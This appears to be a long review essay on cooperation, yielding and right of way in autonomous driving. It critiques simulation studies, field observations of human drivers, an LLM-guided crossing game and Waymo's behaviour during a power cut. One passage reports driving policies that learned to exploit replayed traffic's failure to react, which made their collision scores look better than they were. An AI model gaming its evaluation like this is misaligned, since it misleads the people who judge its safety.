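Toghi and colleagues trained vehicles at many values of *φ* and chose the value that gave the fewest crashes and failed merges, counting both equally. This value lay between complete selfishness and complete altruism. A completely altruistic vehicle gives no weight to its own progress or smooth driving, which makes it hard to learn to drive well.

Coordinated Policy Optimization (CoPO), which Peng, Li and colleagues introduced in 2021, adjusts the angle during training. Each simulated driver learns to maximize a combination of its own reward and the average reward of nearby drivers, with the same cosine and sine weights. CoPO draws each driver's angle from a distribution and shifts that distribution to raise the reward of the whole population.

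CoPO has drivers consider their neighbours in order to improve traffic, and how much they do so varies with each driver's angle. The final angles suit a particular road and reward, so they are not estimates of how considerate real drivers are.

### When the human-like drivers become more aggressive

Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, added a motorway exit to the merge and varied how the human-like drivers behaved. Four autonomous vehicles shared the road with 18 of these drivers, who as a group could be aggressive, moderate, conservative or a random mix with each type equally likely.

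| | Aggressive | Moderate | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time headway (s) | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Standstill gap (m) | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Comfortable braking (m/s²) | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| Politeness when changing lanes | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Hardest braking a lane change may force on others (m/s²) | 12 | 6 | 2 |

Most cars cannot brake at 12 m/s², let alone comfortably. Even the moderate driver brakes harder than Kesting and colleagues' aggressive driver. The labels are also inconsistent across closely related studies. Toghi and colleagues called their human drivers conservative, yet gave them the same headway and standstill gap as the aggressive drivers here.

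Valiente and colleagues treat aggressiveness as a trait and selfishness as a social preference, and they point out that a driver can be cautious for purely selfish reasons. But their driver types vary both at once, because the aggressive driver has a politeness of 0 and the conservative driver a politeness of 1. A difference in results between these types could therefore come from either aggressiveness or selfishness.

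The main finding is that considerate autonomous vehicles improved safety and distance travelled more as the human-like drivers became more aggressive. The following distances in the IDM may explain this. At 25 m/s, with the desired speed of 30 m/s used in the study, an aggressive driver settles about 19 metres behind the car ahead, a moderate one about 38 metres and a conservative one about 113 metres. A merging car needs another driver to make room when the gap is 19 metres, but not when it is 113 metres.

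The next table compares the earlier design of Toghi and colleagues with the new one. The new design uses a different neural network and adds a safety check, which replaces any action that would bring the vehicle too close to a collision.

| Human-like drivers | Runs with a crash, earlier design | Runs with a crash, new design | Average distance, new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 21.3% | 0.2% | 397 m |
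| Moderate | 12.7% | 0.1% | 354 m |
| Conservative | 1.6% | 0% | 281 m |

Both designs reward consideration, so consideration alone did not keep the vehicles safe among aggressive drivers. A third design, which also rewards consideration but lacks the safety check, crashed in 3.1% of runs with these drivers. Much of the remaining improvement probably comes from the check, collision avoidance that the researchers wrote by hand.

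Distance travelled is a misleading measure for comparing the driver populations. Vehicles travelled 41% further among aggressive drivers than among conservative ones, but aggressive drivers are defined to accelerate harder and leave shorter gaps. Distance is a fair measure only for comparing different autonomous vehicles that face the same human-like drivers.

### Who gains when some drivers are considerate?

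The merging driver gains most when another vehicle makes room, because they would otherwise usually crash. But Toghi and colleagues found that both human-driven and autonomous vehicles travelled further on average when the autonomous ones were considerate than when they were selfish. A vehicle that slows down delays those behind it, but the delay fades as the gaps between them shrink and stretch. Some of the extra distance may come from fewer crashes. The vehicle that made room or the cars just behind it could still have lost distance, even though the averages rose.

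Considerate drivers can gain even when nobody is in danger. Suppose ten commuters choose between two roads that join before a bridge. One road has priority where they join and always takes 10 minutes. The other is shorter, but its drivers must yield, so it takes 6 minutes plus 1 for each commuter on the priority road.

If all ten commuters take the yielding road, they have nobody to wait for and each trip takes 6 minutes. If all ten take the priority road, each trip takes 10 minutes. Both arrangements are equilibria, because a commuter who switched alone would take longer.

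Suppose the commuters start evenly split, so the yielding road takes 11 minutes. A selfish commuter on that road learns to switch, which saves a minute but adds a minute to the trip of everyone who stays. The yielding road becomes steadily less attractive until all ten are on the priority road. A different outcome would have saved each of them 4 minutes.

Commuters who give other people's travel time the same weight as their own reach the better outcome. From the even split, a commuter who moves from the priority road to the yielding road still takes 10 minutes but saves the five already there a minute each. A commuter already on the yielding road stays there, because switching would save 1 minute but delay the other four by a total of 4 minutes. Eventually all ten commuters take 6 minutes. With these invented numbers, the considerate commuters themselves end up better off than if everyone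 had been selfish, because drivers with priority do not otherwise experience the delay they cause.

This depends on the starting point and on how many commuters are considerate. If nine selfish commuters are already on the priority road, a considerate tenth commuter who takes the yielding road spends 15 minutes getting to the bridge without helping anyone.

### Cooperation at different shares of autonomous vehicles

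In *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025) used payoffs estimated from real traffic to ask whether cooperation would spread through a population. They studied 7,636 lane changes recorded by Waymo's autonomous cars in American cities, looking each time at the driver changing lanes and the driver who ended up behind.

Chung and colleagues used a clustering program to sort the drivers in each role into two groups, which they labelled cooperative and defective. Cooperative lane changers moved over more slowly and at a shallower angle, while cooperative followers slowed down. By these labels, Waymo's cars cooperated more often than human drivers when changing lanes (69.0% against 57.9%) and when following (33.1% against 26.1%).

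Chung and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are open to question. Followers labelled cooperative slowed by an average of 5 m/s (18 km/h). Some may have been making room, but others may have been braking for a queue or a red light.

Chung and colleagues then estimated payoffs that would make the observed choices likely, assuming that drivers usually but not always choose the action with the higher payoff. They looked for social dilemmas, in which both drivers do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but greed or fear gives at least one a reason to defect. About 4% of lane changes were dilemmas for the driver changing lanes, and about 11% for the follower. Very few had the structure of the game of chicken.

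Conflicts over who goes first may still be common, because Chung and colleagues' definition can exclude them. One of its conditions is that a driver prefers joint cooperation to cooperating alone. If waiting counts as cooperation, the junction game fails this condition, because a driver earns 1 by waiting while the other goes and 0 when both wait.

The simulation places 400 vehicles on a 20-by-20 grid instead of a road, and each one follows a strategy of either always cooperating or always defecting. At every step, the program picks one of the recorded situations, and each vehicle plays it with its neighbours in both roles. Vehicles then tend to copy the strategy of a neighbour that has earned more, but autonomous vehicles copy only autonomous vehicles and human drivers copy only human drivers. At the start, 51% of autonomous vehicles and 42% of human drivers cooperate.

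Chung and colleagues ran the simulation with 20%, 50% and 80% autonomous vehicles. Overall cooperation rose at all three shares, and after 200 steps it was highest at 50%. At 80%, nearly all the autonomous vehicles became cooperative. At 20%, their cooperation barely changed, although human drivers became more cooperative.

The copying rule probably explains much of this. In the standard setting a vehicle has 12 neighbours, so when 20% of vehicles are autonomous, each autonomous vehicle has only two or three of its own kind to copy. When the program shuffled the grid four times every 100 steps, to represent people talking or vehicles exchanging data, cooperation spread faster among whichever kind was in the minority. Real autonomous vehicles do not learn by copying the car beside them, and a company can change its whole fleet with one software update, so having few neighbours to copy may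 not be an obstacle on a real road.

The recordings contain no lane changes between two autonomous vehicles. Chung and colleagues therefore assumed that an autonomous vehicle earns the same payoffs against another autonomous vehicle as against a human driver. When autonomous vehicles make up 80% of traffic, about 64% of encounters are between two of them, so most of the payoffs behind the most striking result are assumed. The recordings also include only completed lane changes, which means they omit followers who refused to cooperate by closing the gap and keeping the other car out, the clearest form of refusal.

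Chung and colleagues present the work mainly as a method, partly because of inaccuracies in the recordings. That seems right, because the simulation shows that cooperation can spread under these payoffs and this copying rule, but this is not enough to predict that it will spread on real roads.

### Do aggressive drivers exploit considerate ones?

Berry (2025), in *Traffic jams and driver behavior archetypes*, reports what looks like a clear case of exploitation. Berry simulates 500,000 drivers in three lanes, with none, half or all of them irresponsible. The irresponsible drivers are selfish, impatient, dangerous, slow or unwilling to leave the left lane, in proportions based on traffic convictions in Ontario. Each driver behind another either follows or overtakes, and receives a payoff.

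| Population | Responsible drivers' average payoff | Irresponsible drivers' average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| All responsible | −0.090 | – |
| Half and half | −0.127 | 0.128 |
| All irresponsible | – | −1.470 |

Irresponsible drivers do better than responsible ones in mixed traffic, but far worse when all the drivers are irresponsible. If real traffic worked like these simulations, everyone would be tempted to drive badly, and they would all be worse off if they did.

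But Berry chose the payoffs, the probability that each type overtakes and a penalty of 0.5 whenever two successive drivers are of different types. The vehicles have no speed or position, and a "traffic jam" is a lane whose payoffs add up to zero or less. The result follows from these choices. All five kinds of irresponsible driver share the same payoffs, so in mixed traffic a slow driver and a dangerous one score almost the same, between 0.147 and 0.149, and the model can't be used to determine which behaviour causes jams.

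The published figures do not match the published equations either. Payoffs between drivers run from −1 to 1, and no penalty applies when everybody is irresponsible, so the published average of −1.470 is impossible. The published formula and probabilities give −0.63 for irresponsible drivers among themselves and −0.25 for responsible ones. This ranks the two groups in the same order as the published figures, but those figures should not be used.

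Berry also concludes that enforcement that increased the number of responsible drivers would make lanes less efficient. The model's results suggest the opposite, since the average payoff, adjusted for jams, is higher when everyone is responsible (about −0.09) than in the mixed population (about −0.31).

The motorway experiments cannot settle the question because their human-like drivers follow fixed formulas. A simulated aggressive driver will take a gap that a considerate vehicle leaves, but cannot learn that such vehicles always leave one. Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) warn in *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* that very cautious autonomous vehicles are vulnerable to aggressive drivers and can cause bottlenecks and accidents by reacting unexpectedly.

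A small change to the merging experiment would test for exploitation. A researcher could fix the considerate vehicles' policy, let the human-like drivers learn, and see whether they start cutting in front of autonomous vehicles more often. The researcher would also have to report each group's delay separately, since the average delay over all vehicles can fall while the considerate vehicles' delay rises.

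In the lane changes from real traffic that Chung and colleagues analysed, 38.6% of human lane changers were classed as defective when the follower was a Waymo car, compared with 43.1% when the follower was human. One would expect the opposite if people were forcing their way in front of Waymo's cars because they expected them to brake. This is weak evidence against exploitation, because Waymo's cars may leave larger gaps, which would make a gentle lane change easier, and some drivers may not have noticed what kind of car was behind them.

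A considerate vehicle could protect itself by working out how cooperative the other driver is. Killing, Villaflor and Dolan studied this in *Learning to Robustly Negotiate Bi-Directional Lane Usage in High-Conflict Driving Scenarios* (2021). In their scenario, two vehicles meet on a street too narrow for both to pass at once. Neither has priority, they cannot communicate, and neither can directly observe how cooperative the other is. The trained policies got through more than 99% of the time.

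That is a good result for safety and for avoiding deadlock, but it does not rule out exploitation, because a vehicle that recognises a stubborn driver and always backs down will also get through. Showing whether stubbornness gives a driver an advantage would require data on who waited, and for how long, at each level of cooperativeness. The street also has no priority rule to follow or break, so the vehicles can only learn to interpret each other's behaviour.

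### Does variety in training make a policy more robust?

Valiente and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained considerate vehicles with each population of human-like drivers, at both the merge and the exit, and tested them in all eight combinations. In their error score, they gave crashes two-thirds of the weight and lost distance one-third.

Vehicles generally did best in the conditions they had trained in. They did worst when they had trained among conservative drivers and were tested among aggressive ones. Valiente and colleagues think the vehicles had learned to rely on people to make room, which aggressive drivers do not do. Sisask and colleagues suspected that their policy in Tartu, which had trained among cooperative copies of itself, had learned a similar reliance.

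Policies trained with the mixed population worked well in other conditions, but so did policies trained with only moderate drivers. The moderate drivers all had the same parameters, so variety between drivers cannot be the whole explanation. Moderate drivers sometimes leave room and sometimes do not, so a vehicle that trains among them has to cope with both. How well a policy carries over seems to depend on the range of situations it encounters in training, and mixing driver types is one way to widen that range.

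The test was also fairly easy for vehicles trained with the mix, because they had already encountered every driver type in the test. A harder test would leave a type out of training, or add drivers whose behaviour the IDM and MOBIL cannot produce at any setting. Killing and colleagues did report that their policies coped with opponents not seen in training.

In *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026) trained one policy, PHASE, to drive many kinds of vehicle. Each vehicle has a target speed of up to 40 m/s, a limit on how strongly it can accelerate and brake, and a body type, such as a car or an articulated lorry. The policy receives these as inputs, just as Gigaflow's drivers receive their reward weights. None of these inputs represents regard for other drivers, so the population is varied but not divided into selfish and considerate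 drivers.

Qiu and colleagues trained the policy on synthetic traffic, using maps of 22 stretches of American highway. They then tested it on 512 ten-second scenes, each with at least one lane change, from recordings of German motorways. A vehicle succeeded if it reached its goal without causing a collision with another vehicle.

| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| PHASE | 96.3% |
| PHASE with a standard training algorithm | 91.9% |
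| PHASE without equal weight for quiet and busy scenes | 87.3% |
| PHASE without gradually harder training | 83.9% |
| Earlier self-play method | 26.6% |
| Earlier method with PHASE's neural network | 43.7% |

The improvement over the earlier method is very large, but the table does not show how much of it comes from the varied vehicles. Each version of PHASE removes some other part of the training and keeps the varied vehicles. Retraining the policy with cars of one size and one acceleration limit, then running the same 512 scenes, would measure their effect.

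The test also covers robustness only to new roads and starting positions, not to unfamiliar drivers, because the same policy controlled all the vehicles.

PHASE does include one rule about blame. When two vehicles collide, only the one behind loses points, unless neither is clearly behind, in which case both do. Qiu and colleagues found this rule important for stable training. It resembles the common presumption that the driver behind is at fault, but it ignores how the vehicle in front got there. If a driver cuts in too close and is hit from behind, only the driver who was already in the lane loses points for the collision. The rule therefore gives vehicles good reason to keep their distance from the car ahead, but much less reason to give way to a car coming up behind in the lane they want to enter.

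## Tests against human drivers and recorded human driving

PHASE encountered only copies of itself, like most of the self-play drivers described so far. Copies can converge on a rule that people do not follow, so researchers also need to compare simulated drivers with human ones. The law explains only part of what people do at junctions, which complicates this comparison.

### What people do when two cars meet

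Björklund and Åberg (2005), in *Driver behaviour in intersections*, asked 1,276 Swedish drivers how often they would yield in ten hypothetical crossings. They told the drivers that neither road was a major road, so the law required them to yield to cars from the right. The side the other car came from strongly affected the answers, but so did the width of the roads and the other driver's behaviour.

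The drivers fell into four groups. One group said they rarely yielded, another said they always did, a third mostly followed the right-hand rule, and the fourth varied from junction to junction. The first three closely resemble the types in the crowded-crossroads simulation, where drivers always went, always waited or followed a priority rule. The fourth has no counterpart because the simulated junctions had no road widths or similar cues for drivers to respond to.

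People may not drive the way they say they do. Björklund (2005) included a small field study in *Driver Interaction* to check drivers' accounts of their own behavior, and concluded that drivers rely on informal as well as formal rules.

Roadside observation in Belgium supports the same conclusion. For *Road Safety Differences Between Priority-Controlled Intersections and Right-Hand Priority Intersections*, De Ceunynck, Polders and colleagues observed two crossroads for 30 hours each in late 2011. One had yield signs, and at the other drivers had to give way to traffic from the right. The roads were equally wide, and at each crossroads one road carried about nine times as much traffic as the other. Drivers took priority that belonged to someone else in 8% of encounters at the crossroads with signs and 27% at the one without. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published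 totals.

| Junction | Road with priority | Meetings | Priority violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield signs | Busier road | 182 | 15 (8%) |
| No signs | Busier road | 86 | 8 (9%) |
| No signs | Quieter road | 115 | 46 (40%) |

Drivers on the quieter road gave way about as reliably without a yield sign as with one. Drivers on the busier road often failed to give way, and more than half of them looked to neither side. De Ceunynck and colleagues conclude that drivers treated the busier road as an implicit main road. They suggest that drivers who knew the junction had stopped expecting anyone from the side, which would be an empirical expectation in Bicchieri's sense. The simulated cars in Cha also came to favour the busier road, although they learned this from their payoffs.

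The legal rule still had a large effect on who went first. At the junction without signs, the car on the busier road went first in 91% of meetings when it had priority and in 40% when it did not. This comparison is close to the test of moving the yield sign, and people pass it, though imperfectly. The policy that Sisask and colleagues trained for Tartu hardly reacted when they hid the stop lines. It followed the legal order in only 41% of encounters, compared with 92% and 73% of meetings in Belgium. The comparison with Belgium is rough, because the Tartu cars were always on course to collide, while some Belgian drivers who went first may have had room to do so without delaying anyone.

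Compliance seems to be lower still at T-junctions. De Ceunynck and colleagues cite an earlier study by Johannessen, in which 75% of drivers followed the right-hand rule at crossroads but only 56% did at three-arm junctions. An automated car programmed to rely on the rule at T-junctions would often mispredict what other drivers do.

Order of arrival also affected who went first. At the junction with yield signs, the odds of a violation were 4.6 times higher when the driver who had to yield arrived first. De Ceunynck and colleagues think this suggests that drivers partly follow a first come, first served rule, but they add that drivers who arrive first may misjudge the other car's speed or distance. Drivers who only avoided collisions would also produce some of this pattern, as in Pal and colleagues' simulation.

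Better compliance with priority rules does not necessarily reduce injuries. A review of 14 studies, cited by De Ceunynck and colleagues, found that replacing the right-hand rule with yield signs reduced injury crashes by about 3%, and the true effect could be zero. Cars on a signed main road tend to go faster, which offsets the benefit of clearer right of way. If a simulation measures only collisions, it could therefore miss a large difference in how well drivers respect priority.

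Drivers yield even less reliably to cyclists. *Yielding behaviour and interaction at bicycle crossings* reports preliminary results from 25 crossings in Swedish cities. 30% of motorists did not yield to cyclists even where signs and markings required it, and fewer yielded where traffic was faster.

Measuring such yielding takes care because drivers also slow down for the junction itself. *Naturalistic yielding behavior of drivers at an unsignalized intersection* (2023) uses drone recordings of a junction in Aachen, where a zebra crossing lies right beside the area in which cars' paths cross. To separate yielding from ordinary caution at the junction, it compares how long drivers who met a pedestrian or cyclist spent slowing down with how long drivers who met nobody did.

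### Do people enforce the informal rules?

A shared habit of favouring the busier road would be a convention, and it would be a social norm only if drivers also thought that others ought to follow it. *Sharing social space with strangers* reports focus groups in which drivers described courtesy as a duty on both sides, "giving the wave" to say thanks, and how they respond when others break the informal rules. Björklund found that aggressive driving sometimes expresses irritation at another driver, and that it can irritate further drivers in turn. These accounts suggest that drivers have normative expectations of each other, and that the sanctions for violating them can also affect people who did nothing wrong.

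Open sanctions were rare in Belgium. At the junction without signs, 54 of the 201 meetings involved a violation, but a driver used the horn, a hand gesture or the headlights in at most nine meetings. At least 45 violations passed without any such signal. The counts do not separate friendly waves from angry ones. The drivers who lost their priority may have accepted that traffic on the busier road would go first, or they may have been annoyed and done nothing.

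### Predicting recorded merges

In 2019, Schwarting and colleagues made an early attempt to check a social model of driving against real traffic. They took 92 merges from recordings of a busy American motorway and predicted each car's path with four methods. In the baseline, each driver treated the others as obstacles that would stay in their lanes. The other three methods modelled the merge as a game and differed in the SVO angles they gave the drivers.

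| Method | Squared error, relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| Other cars as obstacles | 1.000 |
| Game between egoistic drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
| Game with continually updated angles | 0.753 |

The paper's 25% reduction in prediction error comes from comparing the last row with the first. About 5 percentage points of that reduction come just from letting the drivers respond to each other. Compared with the egoistic game, the updated angles reduced the error by about 20%. These are squared errors, so the best predictions had a distance error about 13% smaller than the baseline's.

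The improvement does not establish that drivers cared about each other. An angle that can change at every moment has more freedom to fit the data, and anything that makes a driver slow down will look like consideration. Schwarting and colleagues found that merging drivers were more competitive than drivers already on the motorway, but a merging driver is running out of lane, which could make anyone look competitive. The model also has no term for priority, so it cannot distinguish a driver who insists on right of way from one who is merely selfish.

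### A crossing game at Tsinghua University

Recordings can be used to test a prediction, but people can respond to a simulated driver only in a live experiment. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other controls a vehicle. The pedestrian and vehicle move along straight paths that cross at right angles. Players press one key to speed up and another to slow down, and cannot steer. A game lasts about six seconds.

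Each player starts with 50 points and loses 16.7 for every second spent changing speed, until the 50 are gone. Whoever crosses first gets another 50. If the two collide, the vehicle scores −100 and the pedestrian −150, whatever they had before. If one player accelerates for a second and crosses first while the other brakes for a second, they finish with about 83 and 33 points, a total of about 117. The payoffs resemble those of the junction game.

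The researchers recruited 96 adults and put them in groups of three. In each round, two members of a group played each other while the third played a simple program, and nobody knew who their opponent was. This produced 3,456 games between people. The starting positions and speeds favoured the pedestrian, the vehicle or neither.

Yang and colleagues sorted the games by the pair's combined score and looked for what distinguished the good ones. They identified three principles.

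The first is that the outcome should be predictable. A neural network estimated the chances of three outcomes (pedestrian first, vehicle first, collision) from the last second of movement. The researchers measured the uncertainty of each forecast by its entropy,

*h* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

which is 0 when one outcome is certain and about 1.58 when all three are equally likely. In the best games it fell quickly, and in games that ended in a collision it stayed high until late.

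The second principle is complementary regard for the other player. Yang and colleagues gave each player an SVO angle and found that the two angles added up to about 90° in good games, with one player pressing ahead while the other held back. They calculated these angles from movement alone. If *d* is the amount by which a player's current speed exceeds the typical speed, with pedestrian and vehicle speeds put on one scale, the published formula gives

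tan *φ*₁ × tan *φ*₂ = e^−(*d*₁ + *d*₂)

The angles therefore add up to 90° whenever *d*₁ + *d*₂ = 0. One fast and one slow player meet this condition, but so do two players who move at the typical speed and are about to collide. The measure describes how the players share out speed, so a player who slows down out of fear scores the same as one who slows down out of kindness.

The third principle is to recognise who has the advantage. A player who started closer or faster usually went first. When the starting conditions were equal, the vehicle went first more often, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its smaller collision penalty.

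The random equilibrium would tend to produce the opposite bias. The pedestrian has more to lose, so the vehicle would have to go less often than the pedestrian does. The observed bias makes more sense if people used the difference between the roles as a cue, like the animals in Maynard Smith and Parker's contests. People may also have brought a habit of keeping clear of cars into the laboratory. Swapping the two penalties would help to distinguish these explanations.

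### Where the 43% comes from

Yang and colleagues then wrote the three principles into instructions for large language models. These models respond too slowly for a six-second game, so the first test used recordings. At 6,924 moments from the human games, a model took over one player for two seconds while the other player's recorded movement continued. Without the principles, three of the five models had a higher estimated risk of collision than people did and were no more likely to go first. With the principles, the same three had a lower risk than people and went first about as often. However, the instructions also came with extra data, including the uncertainty measure and both players' SVO angles, so the principles may not account for all of the improvement.

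For live games, the researchers trained small, fast networks to copy one model's decisions under four sets of instructions. Each of 24 new participants played 18 games against each network. Pairs of a participant and the network trained on the three principles scored 43% more than pairs of people had in the first experiment.

In the published scores, the 96 original participants averaged about 41 points each when they played each other, or 83 per pair. Pairs of one person and the agent averaged about 119, of which the person received 68 and the agent about 51. Most of the gain therefore went to the person, which fits an agent that often lets the other player go first.

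One of the other networks copied a model that gave more weight to avoiding a collision than to crossing. The network with the principles scored only 12% more per pair than this cautious network, which therefore scored about 28% more than human pairs. Collision avoidance without any of the three principles thus achieved nearly two-thirds of the principled network's improvement over human pairs.

This is unsurprising given the scoring rule. A pair loses 250 points for a collision and earns about 120 for a smooth game, so each percentage point of collisions avoided adds nearly 4 points to the average. A difference of ten percentage points in the collision rate would account for the whole gap between the agents and the human pairs.

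The principles helped in a way that caution could not when a network played against a copy of itself. Versions that ignored who had the advantage scored worse in these games. Like identical cars at a junction, the copies needed a visible difference to settle who went first. Networks trained to imitate the human games also scored lower than the one with the principles. Among these, the network trained only on the best human games did worse than those trained on a wider range, probably because it had never learned how to recover from a bad start.

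### How far a points game stands for a road

The game's penalty for a crash is very small. Ignoring the points lost by changing speed, a pedestrian is certain to earn 50 points by letting the vehicle go. Going earns 100 points without a collision and loses 150 with one, so a pedestrian trying to maximize points should accept a collision risk of up to 20%. For the vehicle, the limit is 25%. Nobody would accept such risks on a street, and Soni and Fox's pedestrians also gave little weight to a collision when they had little to fear.

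Yielding also has little downside in the game, because a round ends as soon as one player has crossed and the player who yields never has to wait. However, the researchers paid participants according to their final ranking, so one person's loss could raise another's pay. They describe the task as offering no reward for harming the other player, but the ranking may have led some people to compete harder than they would have for points alone.

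The game had no crosswalk, sign or traffic law, and participants could not wave or complain. The three principles are better described as features of successful coordination than as social norms, because the experiment did not measure what players thought others ought to do. Some of the features also follow from the scoring. Players lost points for changing speed, so the highest-scoring games were bound to be those in which they settled early who would go first.

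The third principle transfers least well to real traffic. Under the instructions, an agent driving the vehicle was supposed to be more assertive because it would lose less in a collision. At a real crosswalk, the same reasoning would lead drivers to push ahead of people they could hurt, often illegally. The experiment is good evidence that people and agents can use a visible difference to decide who goes first, but which difference they should use depends on the place.

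### Anchoring self-play to human driving

Instead of writing principles down, researchers can pull a learning driver towards recorded human behaviour. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, did this with very little data. They first trained a network to imitate human drivers, using between 10 minutes and 30 hours of driving by experts at the wheel of Waymo's cars. Then they trained a separate policy by self-play, with a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They added a penalty for straying from the imitator:

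training loss = self-play loss + 0.075 × *D*(imitator, policy)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is large when the policy rarely takes an action to which the imitator assigns a high probability in the same situation. The imitator drives badly on its own, but using it in training favors one successful way of driving over another.

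The main test was human replay, in which the policy drives one car and all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The table gives the results for 10,000 scenes not in the training data. The last row shows SMART, a model that learned mainly by imitation.

| Policy | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
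| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

With 30 minutes of data, the at-fault collision rate fell to a third of the rate for self-play alone, and below the rate for a model trained on the full dataset. More data made no clear difference to that rate. The share of at-fault collisions severe enough to carry a substantial risk of serious injury also fell, from 23.3% to 2.0%.

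Collisions overall fell by only about a quarter, because those not counted as the policy's fault rose from 0.6% to 1.3%. The anchored policy also left the road more often, so the share of scenes it completed without failure hardly changed (96.8% against 96.7%). It drove much more slowly, averaging 6.4 seconds per scene instead of 3.8, and a slower car gives the replayed cars behind it more opportunity to hit it.

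A car is counted as "at fault" in a collision if it was moving towards the other vehicle and that vehicle was in front of it, regardless of which had right of way. If a side-road car pulls out illegally and a main-road car hits it in the side, the main-road car is counted as at fault. The figures are therefore weak evidence of whether the policy gave way to traffic with priority.

Cornelisse and colleagues report that the anchored policy kept longer distances, cut in less and yielded at junctions, but they judged this from videos and did not count who went first. They also tested the policies on the 200 scenes in which the recorded paths crossed most often. At-fault collisions rose to 2.6% for the policy anchored with 30 minutes of data, compared with 4.9% for self-play alone and 2.7% for SMART. The anchor still helped in these harder scenes, but its lead over imitation almost disappeared.

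### What a realism score measures

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) had already anchored self-play to a much larger imitation model trained on the whole Waymo dataset. That model receives the entire scene as input and rates each action by how likely a human driver would be to take it, while the self-play policy receives only what is within 50 metres. Anchoring raised the policy's realism score from 0.710 to 0.741. The best imitation model scored 0.766 but ran about ten times more slowly.

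A direct reward for likely actions helped much less than a penalty on the divergence. The reward pushes a driver towards the most common action in each situation, whereas the penalty preserves the spread of human choices. For example, if 70% of drivers at a junction wait for a certain gap and 30% go, a policy that always waits takes the most common action but does not reproduce the 30% who go.

The realism score measures how closely simulated traffic matches recorded traffic in speed, distance to others, position on the road and similar features. In one scene, the recorded car turned into a car park, while the simulated car legally drove straight on and received a low score. Chang and colleagues add that when a recording error makes a car appear to leave the road or hit something, a simulated car that does the same scores higher. A simulated driver could therefore score lower for obeying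 a priority rule that the recorded driver broke, which would happen quite often with the Belgian data.

Chang and colleagues also used their simulated traffic to grade 38 other driving programs. Their grades agreed less with grades from replayed human driving than an imitation model's grades did. The researchers take this as a sign that their traffic reacts more naturally. They may be right, since replayed cars do not react at all, but unrealistic traffic could also lower the agreement.

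### What recorded drivers cannot do

In replay, recorded drivers wait or go exactly when they did in the recording, whatever the policy does. Suppose a side-road driver waited for a main-road car to pass and pulled out at second 5. If a policy drives the main-road car slightly more slowly and reaches the conflict area at second 6, the recorded driver still pulls out at second 5 and the two collide. A real driver would have seen the car and waited another second or two.

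The error can also favor the policy. If the recorded main-road driver slowed down to let somebody out, the replayed car slows down again, however the policy behaves. A policy that pushes in at that moment gets through and appears to fit in well. If the same policy had pushed in front of a driver who meant to keep going, the replayed car would have driven on without braking or honking.

Recorded drivers cannot respond to a policy by giving up their priority or insisting on it. Replay can therefore show whether the policy fits in once other people have settled who goes first, but not how it would settle this with them. Yang and colleagues limited their replays to two seconds for this reason.

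A policy can even learn to exploit the fact that replayed cars don't react. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies directly against replayed traffic, the at-fault collision rate in replay fell to between 0.2% and 0.3%, lower than for any policy in the table. The same policies had at-fault collisions in 0.8% to 1.2% of cases when they drove among copies of themselves, because avoiding cars that never respond is a different skill from driving among cars that do.

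Cornelisse and colleagues repeated the 200 hard scenes with simulated traffic that follows the IDM, and the anchor reduced at-fault collisions from 3.8% to 2.8%. These cars can brake, but the IDM has no rules for right of way, so they cannot negotiate over priority either.

A better test would repeat the 63 Tartu encounters in a driving simulator, with the policy driving one car and a person driving the other, and move the stop line between runs. Researchers would need to record who went first and how long each waited, and ask the human drivers whether the other car had behaved as it should. Giving the drivers a working horn would also show whether they would honk when they thought it hadn't.

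## Autonomous vehicles at junctions on public roads

Drivers in many American cities already share junctions with autonomous cars. Waymo, a robotaxi company affiliated with Google, operates in 15 of these cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Company statements and regulators' files describe the cars' failures but rarely record which vehicle went first at an ordinary junction.

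### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark light as an all-way stop, as California tells human drivers to do. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but some stopped at junctions and stayed there.

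Waymo (2026) explained why in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. When a traffic light is out, a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it should proceed, and it waits for the answer. Some signals were out by noon, and for the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 PM, requests rose well above usual and answers took longer. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes later.

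Waits can grow long even when requests arrive only slightly faster than remote workers can answer them. Waymo has not published the real figures, but suppose workers can answer 10 requests a minute and 12 arrive. After half an hour, 60 cars are waiting and a new request takes 6 minutes to reach the front of the queue. Human drivers who are unsure at an unlit traffic light decide for themselves, so one driver's uncertainty does not delay another's decision. A simulation with hundreds of copies of Waymo's driving policy would not have shown these delays unless it included the remote workers.

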